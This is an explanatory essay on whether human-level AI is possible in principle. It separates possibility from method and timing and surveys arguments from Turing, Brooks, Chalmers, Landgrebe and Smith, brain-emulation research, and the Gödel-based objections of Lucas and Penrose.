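# Whether human-level AI is a question of timing and method or of possibility

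## Possibility, method and date as three separate questions

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, the intellectual work that people can do. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued since at least 1950 about whether anyone could build such a machine, and the argument is hard to follow because participants are often answering different questions. One person denies that any machine could ever match a human mind. Another thinks that some machine could, but not the kind that AI companies are building now. A third accepts the goal and the methods but expects the work to take a century.

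It helps to ask separately whether human-level AI can be built, by what method, and by when. If a method fails, that is evidence against that method, but a different one may still work. If a forecast date passes without human-level AI, the forecaster was wrong about the date. Only a "no" to the first question settles the other two, and that answer needs the strongest argument because it has to cover machines nobody has thought of yet.

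### Grades of possibility

The word "can" has several meanings, even with method and date set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with examples of things that cannot be so for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked.

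Four grades of possibility matter for machines. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics; the encyclopedia's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train at 150 miles an hour. It is technically feasible if people could achieve it with knowledge and resources they could acquire. It is practical by a given date if people could achieve it by then, starting from what they have now. "Possible in principle" means only that something is logically and physically possible, regardless of the resources or time it would take.

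The trip from London to New York, about 5,570 kilometres, shows how a claim can pass at one grade of possibility and fail at the next. Making the trip in a hundredth of a second is logically possible, because it involves no contradiction, but physically impossible, because light itself needs nearly twice as long. Making it in a minute is physically possible, since the traveller stays far below the speed of light. But speeding up for half the way and braking for the other half would mean more than six hundred times the force of gravity, and nobody knows how to keep a passenger alive through that. A fifty-minute trip looks technically feasible, since rockets already fly several times faster than it would require, but no such passenger service exists yet for someone who has to be in New York tonight.

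Anything logically impossible is also impossible at every later grade, and a working machine would prove possibility at all four. Failure to build a human-level machine by a given date, however, is only weak evidence that it is impossible at any earlier grade. Writers who call AGI "impossible" therefore need to specify which grade they mean. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot capture a system as complex as the brain. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they have shown at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

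People also say "possible" when they mean only that they cannot rule something out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. Before chemists had done the right experiments, nobody could rule out that gold's atomic number was 78. It is 79, and on a view the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, a substance with any other number would not have been gold at all. So something can look possible to careful people even though it never was. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a human-level machine, but that does not prove such a machine could exist. It is still a good reason to ask anyone who says "impossible" what the obstacle is.

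### What counts as human level

The answer also depends on what the machine has to do. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, for example, changed his definition in public. In The Hinternet (2025), he argued that human beings could never hope to have AGI, which he took to be a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". Speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, is such a task, and ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025. He expected that to change by 2027. But there are also village dialects with no name, and private words used only in single households, such as those of five-year-old twins who call cows "bows" to see how their mother's face changes, or lovers who say "cleepy" for "sleepy". He argued that no machine could already have all of these. He anticipated the reply that engineers could quickly adapt the system to a new dialect, and answered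 that by that standard a system with only English would also count as general, since engineers could adapt it to Russian.

The argument is valid enough, but by its standard no single person has human-level intelligence either, since no one speaks Karakalpak as well as every village dialect and every couple's private language.

In a follow-up in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu conceded that defenders of AGI never meant this. He wrote that they would do better to speak of a system capable in principle of *learning* any intellectual task a human could do. Such a machine need not already know Karakalpak, but on meeting the language it must be able to work out the sounds and grammar, as a human linguist might, and then learn to communicate in it. Under this definition the dialects and the twins are no longer counterexamples, and the remaining question is how well machines learn. Smith-Ruiu still did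 not say that AGI is possible. He admitted that his first essay had shifted from "any intellectual task" to "any task", but he defended the shift. He argued that people do not really wish to perform intellectual tasks, but to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong, and that this wish is the real cause of what they do. His complaint is about what we choose to value in human beings, so no result about machine learning could answer it. He also did not mean that AGI was contrary to logic or physics when he called it impossible, since his first essay had allowed that it would be possible in a nightmare world of universal surveillance, where neural implants let a machine learn each private game as soon as its players do.

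Another definition requires a machine that can do every mainly non-physical job. This leaves out the twins but is in some ways a harder test. A job involves months of responsibility and many small decisions that no one writes down, so a machine might manage each task on a list and still do the job badly.

Another definition also requires a capable body. Turing (1950) thought it an advantage of his test that it separated physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Someone who requires hands, balance and touch could fairly deny that a machine has reached human level if it can prove theorems but cannot clear a table.

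The most demanding definition of human-level AI requires consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the machine, and it is also the hardest to test. Someone who holds this definition could see a machine do every office job in the economy and still call human-level AI impossible, without contradicting someone who uses a weaker definition and says it has arrived. A machine that can do, or learn to do, people's intellectual work needs neither a body nor an inner life, and most of the dispute about possibility is about this kind of machine.

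### Computation and the physical world

Arguments that such a machine is possible in principle lean on an idea about calculation and an idea about what people are made of.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It follows simple rules, which *Computation and the Brain* paraphrases as "if you are in state P and have input Q, then do R". A universal Turing machine can read the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and do whatever that machine would do. It is the basic logical model of almost every modern computer.

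The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In the 1930s, people called "computers" did such calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes following fixed rules as using a finite number of exact instructions to get a result in a finite number of steps, with no equipment beyond paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity.

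The thesis is about what rules can achieve in principle, not how long they take. For example, the clerk can follow rules to test whether a formula in elementary logic is true in every case, by listing every combination of true and false for the statements in it and checking them one by one. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations. Ten statements give 1,024, which the clerk could check in an afternoon. A hundred give about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

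People often read too much into the Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher John Searle inferred from it that a digital computer could trivially simulate the operations of the brain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Church and Turing argued only about people who calculate by rote, and their arguments don't support claims about brains or about machines in general. Applying the thesis to the brain requires a much stronger conjecture, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed it in 1985. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics and is still an open question. A Turing machine works in separate steps, so it can't perfectly copy a system whose quantities vary continuously, but can at most simulate it to any chosen accuracy. Even that may be impossible for some systems.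 The mathematicians Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying a familiar equation can behave in ways no Turing machine could reproduce, though nobody knows whether the necessary starting conditions could occur in nature.

Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including the mind, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can differ in symmetry only if their dots differ. Physicalists likewise think that two physically identical worlds could not differ in what anyone thinks or feels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the view has been dominant in philosophy since around the 1960s, and one major reason is that everything with a cause, including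 human action, seems to have a physical cause.

Physicalism and the view that computers can match human abilities are independent. A physicalist may believe that the brain does something no Turing machine can copy, while someone who rejects physicalism can still expect a computer to do all of a lawyer's work.

### Two founding texts

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposal started from a conjecture about possibility, that people could in principle describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it. The conjecture also implies a method, which is to build the machine from such a description. McCarthy and his colleagues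 suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and too small, but thought the major obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs. The nearest they came to a date was suggesting that a carefully selected group might, in a single summer, make a significant advance on one or more of the problems, which included language, abstraction and self-improvement.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. If nobody ever manages to describe intelligence precisely, but a machine acquires it from examples, then the conjecture was wrong about the method but right that machine intelligence is possible. The proposal left some room for other methods, since its list of topics included networks of artificial neurons. It also assumed that a computer can simulate any machine that does a job. The Church-Turing thesis is not enough to support that assumption, which is closer to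 Deutsch's conjecture about physics.

Turing (1950) had been more careful five years earlier, though *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* also raises all three questions. He set aside "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human being and a machine and has to tell which is which. He asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" at this game, which is a question about possibility in principle, not about the computers of 1950.

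Turing also gave a date. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would then fool at least three interrogators in ten. The roboticist Rodney Brooks retells this in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018) as a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, a much bolder forecast than Turing's.

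The date depended on a view about method. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce roughly the 10⁹ digits he thought the game required, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed to program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, which would make it fairly easy to program. The experimenter would build one "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness can think of a change to fix it. The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments and partly on instructions in a symbolic language. Turing had tried this on a simple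 machine and did not consider the experiment really successful. He also noted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, so his method, unlike the Dartmouth conjecture, did not require a precise description of intelligence.

Turing acknowledged that all this was conjecture and that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Success in 2000 would have proved that a computer can play the imitation game well, but failure would have counted only against his fifty-year prediction, and perhaps against the child machine as a method, not against his claim that some imaginable computer could do it.

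### Four positions

Most positions today combine answers to the three questions. Landgrebe and Smith deny that human-level AI is possible, so the questions of method and date do not arise for them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, expects human-level machines but does not think that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, will lead to them. Brooks regards human-level intelligence as the goal that drew most researchers into the field, and as a long way off. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. LeCun's and Brooks's views are compatible, since a person can think both that the current methods are wrong and that the right ones are decades away.

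| Position | Holder | Can it be done? | By what means? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Landgrebe and Smith | No | None, because mathematics cannot model the brain well enough | Never |
| Possible by other methods | LeCun | Yes | Systems that learn how the world behaves, and not LLMs alone | Depends on finding the new methods |
| Possible but distant | Brooks | Yes, in principle | Long research on many hard problems | A long way off |
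| Possible and near | Amodei | Yes | Further development of current methods | Within years |

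## The argument that people are machines

Brooks thinks that human-level machines are possible in principle because he believes the world is already full of them. Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, makes the case over two chapters, in between stories about his laboratory's robots. As premises and conclusions, it goes like this:

1. A human body consists of biomolecules, such as proteins and DNA, and simpler molecules such as water. They interact according to rules that come from physics and chemistry.
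2. Anything that consists entirely of parts interacting by such rules is a machine.
3. Therefore people are machines.
4. People have intelligence and emotions.
5. Therefore some machines have intelligence and emotions.
6. Therefore people could in principle build another machine that has them, even one of silicon and steel.

The first five lines use people as an existence proof, a single example showing that a kind of thing can exist. Brooks (2000) had already used the same example in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* He wrote that we are machines that want things and have real emotions, so it should be possible to build machines that want and feel from something other than flesh. He spent more time on emotion than on intelligence because he thought most people already accepted that computers can reason, but held on to emotion as the last thing that made people special.

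Brooks uses "machine" to mean a collection of components that interact by rules, with nothing in it beyond what mathematics, physics and chemistry can explain. (He admits that he chose the word partly to "brutalize the reader a little".) His definition makes line 2 true, and a physicalist should accept line 1. So the argument up to line 5 is about as likely to be sound as physicalism is to be true.

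Line 6 is less safe. Brooks argues for it by small changes. A machine with the same matter as some living person, in the same arrangement, would surely think and feel as that person does. It wouldn't have to be an exact copy, because every new baby differs from everyone before it and still grows up to think and feel. Brooks concludes that we could alter the design little by little until we had something of silicon and steel that still worked like a person. But changes that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Somebody who thinks that living cells do something silicon can't do will say that at some point the altered machine would stop working like a person, and Brooks gives no reason to think otherwise. Such a critic can still accept that we are machines, though Brooks says that objections of this kind come down to denying it. What a machine can do depends partly on its parts,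 as with a clock and a diesel engine, which are both machines even though no arrangement of clock parts will pull a freight train.

Even if some physical system can be intelligent, it doesn't follow that a digital computer can be. Brooks knew this. In 2000 he had written that large enough computers could model all the interactions between our molecules, but added "(we think)". In the book he allows that people may well be more than conventional computers, and takes no position on whether they are.

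### Talbott's complaint about the premises

The essayist Stephen Talbott thought even line 1 was bluster. In his review of Brooks's book, also titled *Flesh and Machines* (Talbott 2003), he accuses Brooks of asserting his premises without arguing for them. Brooks writes that molecular interactions are all there is, and Talbott asks what this "all" amounts to. He argues that a bottom-up explanation of a person has to begin with quantum physics, where physicists gave up mechanical models long ago and can't tell whether they have reached the bottom. Talbott thinks that beginning at a higher level, such as molecules, is arbitrary, since one could just as well begin with the living organism or with consciousness. He adds that the inside of a cell does not look much like machinery, because the cell keeps its order as a whole and each part, including DNA, is an effect as well as a cause.

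Talbott has a point that Brooks gives little argument for line 1, which he mostly reports as a central tenet of molecular biology and then repeats. But the usual case for physicalism, that whatever bodies do seems to have a physical cause, supports line 1 better than Brooks does. The argument also doesn't need a lowest level of description. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold without knowing what quarks consist of. The choice of level isn't arbitrary, because a level is low enough if a model at that level predicts what the thing does. Parts that are causes and effects of each other are also common in ordinary machines, as when a thermostat changes the temperature of a room, which in turn changes the thermostat.

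Talbott's criticism does work against a second claim, which Brooks doesn't separate from the first. Brooks says that we are much like Genghis, a walking robot he built from simple rules, and that we differ from it in quantity, not in quality. That doesn't follow from our being machines in his sense, and later in the same chapter he bets against it himself.

Both men also explain away their opponents' views by appealing to psychology, which has no bearing on whether people are machines. Brooks says his critics can't bear to give up feeling special, and Talbott, borrowing from Carl Jung, suspects that reductionists feel inferior.

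### The missing "juice"

If living things are machines, good models of them should start to behave like living things, but by 2002 they hadn't. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray put one self-copying program into the memory of a simulated computer, in a system called Tierra, and let it evolve through copying errors. Parasites soon appeared that were less than half the length of the original program and relied on longer programs to copy them. Then progress stopped, despite years of further work and experiments on thousands of linked computers. A few years after Tierra, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, built from blocks, that could swim, crawl and fight over a green cube, but that work stalled too.

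Brooks lists four possible reasons. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their simulated worlds might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or their models might leave out something about biology that nobody has noticed. He favors the last, and calls the missing thing "the juice". He compares this to a physics simulator whose programmer has left out mass. Falling objects look right, since everything falls at the same rate, but collisions will be wrong however the programmer adjusts the other settings. He thinks the juice is a piece of mathematics, not a new force or substance, and compares it to the idea of computation. A mathematician of the 1890s could have learned that idea in a few days, but scientists who had never thought of it could study a working computer for years without understanding it.

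The inventor Ray Kurzweil objects in *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002) that Brooks never quite explains what the juice is. Brooks admits that he doesn't know and can offer only analogies. He also concedes that he is proposing "new stuff" with no data behind it, which he had criticized Penrose and Chalmers for doing. The juice is therefore useless as a guide for engineers, but it doesn't weaken the argument that human-level AI is possible, because people might find a missing piece of mathematics.

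Brooks isn't sure that people will ever build a robot human. He retells a colleague's story about a pet raccoon that was dexterous enough to undo fasteners and get at food, though no one imagined that raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, an interview about his book, he said that maybe we're just not smart enough to build a robot human. This doubt concerns technical feasibility and doesn't dispute that a robot human is possible in principle.

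Later work on computer vision tested part of Brooks's bet. He had suggested that vision might need a juice of its own before machines could recognise objects or read facial expressions. His example of a wrong setting was that neural networks might need five layers instead of the usual three, which he thought was perhaps a vain hope. In 2012 a network with eight layers recognised objects in photographs much more accurately than its rivals, and deeper ones followed. These networks used far more data and computing power than researchers had in 2002, but most of the mathematics was decades old. So for vision, at least, the explanations Brooks thought less likely did better than the one he bet on, though nobody has shown the same for life as a whole.

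Kurzweil proposed finding the remaining principles by reverse engineering the brain, which means studying a working brain to learn how it operates. Brooks had objected that this neglected the neurotransmitters and hormones that surround neurons. Kurzweil replied that these chemicals carry relatively little information and are easier to model than the neurons themselves.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

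Eight years later the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea of copying a brain into a stricter argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A machine here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, which is close to Brooks's definition. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The emulation doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say on a given day. "Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers measures intelligence only by a system's outputs, so that the argument doesn't depend on whether an emulation is conscious.

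A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war, a ban or a general lack of interest could be one. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent human-level AI as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. But he concedes that the boundary is blurry. If emulating a brain turned out to cost more than the world economy produces, you could call that a defeater, which would leave the argument intact, or a lack of capacity, which would make premise 2 false.

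Premise 1 is a weaker claim than physicalism. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that it is not physical, although Brooks calls him a hard-nosed materialist. His argument fails only if something non-physical also steers our behaviour in a way that nobody could reproduce. He sees little evidence for that but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The best-known objection to premise 3 is John Searle's, that an emulation might behave like a person and understand nothing. Chalmers sets it aside here by considering only outputs.

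Chalmers also has an answer to the gap in Brooks's argument. Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can simulate. Chalmers replies that we could then build a machine that uses those processes too, since nothing in the argument requires a digital computer. This reply works, but if Penrose were right, everyone now trying to reach human-level AI with digital chips would be using the wrong method, even though the goal would still be possible in principle.

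The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, premise 2. Chalmers supports it with the steady progress of brain science and with the claim that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. His later reply to critics, which has the same main title, *The Singularity*, adds a rough timetable. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these seat-of-the-pants estimates. He also makes a point that applies to the juice. Brute-force copying might produce human-level AI before anyone understood why it worked, and the theory could come later, from experiments on the copy. But the copy won't work if the scan leaves out something that matters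 as much as mass does in a collision.

### The argument from physics

Chalmers's claim about microphysical processes is close to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, requires the computer to work "by finite means" and to simulate physical systems "perfectly". The first requirement is modest. The computer must work in steps, each step must change only a finite part of it, and the rule for the change must be one that someone can write down in full. The second is more demanding, because no one must be able to distinguish the simulation from the real system by any experiment on the inputs and outputs.

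A Turing machine fails that test for continuous systems, so Deutsch designed a universal quantum computer on paper and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if the machine is a quantum computer of this kind. His computer can calculate only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, although it does some tasks faster. An ordinary computer can imitate it to any chosen accuracy, given enough time.

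Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument for machine intelligence that rests on this principle, in order to reject it. In slightly simpler form, it runs:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system that starts in the state ψ(0) will at time *t* be in the state ψ(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ) ψ(0).
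3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.
4. Therefore nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

In the formula, ħ is a constant of nature and *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, including every interaction between its parts. Given *H* and a complete description of the system now, the formula gives a complete description of it later. A brain isn't isolated, so the simulation would also have to include whatever reaches the brain through the senses and the blood.

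If the principle is true, this argument closes the gap in Brooks's version, at least for quantum computers and in principle for ordinary ones. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections, one of which is that the principle is a conjecture. They are right, since nobody has derived it from the known laws of physics. Deutsch gives it the same standing as the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. The clearest doubts about the principle concern extreme cases such as evaporating black holes, rather than ordinary matter such as a brain. Physicists still lack a theory that joins quantum mechanics to gravity, which they would need to describe those extreme cases.

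Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. It would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic process, where one history is a poor guide to the others. But human-level AI doesn't have to predict its environment any better than people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds well to open environments without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation with the same inputs would respond the same way.

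Their remaining objection is much better. The argument shows that a computer could simulate the brain if someone supplied *H* and the starting state, and they deny that anyone ever will. They call themselves strict materialists and write that they do not claim a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. So the second gap is between a computer being able to simulate the brain and our being able to obtain the model. They use "impossible" to mean technically infeasible, and do not dispute possibility in principle.

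### Particles or neurons

According to Landgrebe and Smith, using the formula on a human brain would require specifying the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, about as many as the brain has atoms. That could take far more than 10²⁶ numbers, because a full description of *n* particles with just two states each can take 2ⁿ. Measurement also cannot in general reveal what quantum state a system is in, as Deutsch's paper explains, so nobody will ever obtain a brain's exact quantum state.

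People who work on brain emulation don't propose to simulate every particle in the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines whole brain emulation as a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The usual choice is neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and synapses, the connections between them. By common estimates, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. There are at least a hundred billion particles for every synapse, so the size of the task depends on how much of that detail matters.

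There is good reason to think that very few of the brain's individual particles matter to intelligent behaviour. The brain replaces its molecules all the time, and a hot bath changes the motion of an enormous number of particles without erasing what a person knows. Landgrebe and Smith reply that psychoactive substances badly disturb thinking, which they take to show that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function. This shows that chemistry matters and that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough, but not that every particle matters. Anaesthetists work successfully with doses and concentrations rather than individual particles. Even if each synapse needed a thousand numbers to describe its chemistry, the total would be at most 10¹⁸, a hundred million times smaller than 10²⁶.

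So the figure of 10²⁶ particles doesn't show that the model is out of reach. Whether anyone can get the smaller model is a question for laboratory research, which is still far from producing one of a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists three requirements for emulation: recordings of brain activity, maps of brain structure, and working models connected to a body. Work on all three has advanced considerably since 2008.

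Brain mapping has advanced furthest. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 100,000 neurons, followed in 2024. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces another, of a male fly, and a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. The combination is valuable because wiring alone does not show what the neurons do. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system and its links with the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea of central control. An emulation of the brain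 alone would therefore miss part of this coordination.

Models of the worm reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fly reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced the first complete brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a simulated body, according to Nemitz (2026), *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*. The emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The model receives signals from a virtual fly's senses, and its output moves the virtual body.

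The company's claim that this is a real copy of a biological brain goes beyond the evidence. According to Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, the brain model takes its wiring from a fly but relies on machine learning to predict which neurotransmitter each neuron uses. Most wiring maps still lack this chemical detail, so Brooks's complaint about the neglected bath of chemicals holds up well. Nobody could check the copy properly either, because no method has yet recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers can see that a virtual fly walks like a fly, but not whether its neurons fire as a fly's do.

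| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 7,000 | Full wiring map; models that reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | over 125,000 in Eon's model | 50 million in Eon's model | Full wiring maps; a model that drives a virtual body |
| Human | about 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | No full wiring map and no emulation |

A human brain has almost 700,000 times as many neurons as Eon's model. Going from a wiring map of the worm to one of the fly took 38 years and multiplied the number of neurons by about 400. At that rate of growth, a wiring map of a human brain would arrive around 2110. This estimate rests on only two maps, and a map is only one of the three requirements, but it fits Chalmers's "within centuries" better than it fits hopes for the next decade.

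Human-level AI may not require copying a brain, though. Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence with no foresight and no model of anything, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. Artificial evolution and machine learning could both do this by routes quite unlike the human one. But human intelligence may have been a matter of luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants would still find that it had evolved. Because of worries like this, Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. Landgrebe and Smith would reject these other routes anyway. They say that a trained network is also a mathematical model, and that no sample of past human behaviour can prepare it for what people and their surroundings do next.

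## Objections from Gödel's theorem and from the Chinese room

Chalmers's emulation argument has two well-known opponents. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks no computer could do everything a human mathematician does. John Searle thinks a computer might do all of it and still understand nothing. Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's theorem, a result in logic that the philosopher John Lucas had used before him.

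### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with exact rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if its rules never yield both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

His method was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0 = 0" then becomes the number 121. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too, and "formula 121 has a proof" becomes the claim that some number stands in a certain arithmetical relation to 121. In this way Gödel built a formula, which logicians call the Gödel sentence of the system, that amounts to:

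> The system cannot prove this sentence.

Suppose a consistent system could prove its Gödel sentence, which states that it has no proof in that system. Anyone could check the proof step by step inside the system, which would also prove there that the sentence has a proof. But that is the denial of the sentence, and a consistent system can't prove both. So the system can't prove its Gödel sentence, which means the sentence is true.

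Gödel's second theorem follows from this. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, because if it could, it could also prove its Gödel sentence.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument goes like this:

1. A computer follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
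2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the computer cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician is not that computer.
5. The same goes for every other computer, so no computer is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add a system's Gödel sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would have a new one. A program that kept adding Gödel sentences forever would also have one. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must move first by naming the machine that is supposed to match a mind.

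Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He granted that every digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too. And someone who beats one machine in this way hasn't beaten all machines at once, since another machine may be able to answer the question.

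Lucas replied that he claimed only to be different from whichever machine his opponent named, not better than all machines. That is a fair answer, because one difference is enough to show that two things are not the same. Human error is a more serious problem for him. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems, in which every statement has a proof. Lucas answered that people who notice a contradiction in their views give up one half of it, so they are fallible but not inconsistent. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) gives him some support by extending Gödel's result to reasoners who make mistakes and correct them, provided that what they finally settle on is true. So pointing out that people make mistakes isn't enough to defeat the argument.

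Step 3 is the weak premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the computer can prove that too. The mathematician can conclude more than the computer only by knowing that the system is consistent. That may be reasonable to claim about a textbook system of arithmetic, but it is much harder to claim about a system that reproduces all the mathematical reasoning a human brain can do, which might be as complicated as the brain.

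Lucas thinks that we may assert our own consistency, since we have to assume it to think at all and can resolve to remove any contradiction we find. But we can resolve to remove contradictions without knowing that there are none. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, the common-sense way of reasoning about collections, which turned out to be inconsistent. And even if I knew that my own reasoning was consistent, I wouldn't know that a system on a printout was consistent unless I also knew that the printout described me.

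### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose tried to repair this in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers found two separate arguments in the book. Both are about soundness. A sound system proves only truths, which is a stronger property than consistency.

The premises of the better-known argument are that we know we are sound and that we know some formal system F captures our reasoning. We would then know that F is sound, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true, even though F can't prove it. Chalmers objects that if we are F, we can't find that out by introspection. A neuroscientist might discover it by studying brains, but she would be relying on information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent F from proving its Gödel sentence using such information.

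Penrose also argues that we could inspect F's axioms and rules and see that each is valid. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, with no neat list of axioms to inspect. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complex as the program.

Penrose put his other argument near the end of a long chapter, where most commentators missed it. Chalmers thinks it much the better of the two, and simplifies it roughly as follows:

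1. Suppose that I know I am F.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with the true statement "I am F" added.
3. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F with the knowledge that I am F.
6. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

This argument works even if nobody inspects F. It shows only that I could never know that I am F, though I might still be F. That would still be a serious result, because it would mean that brain science could never discover which program we are.

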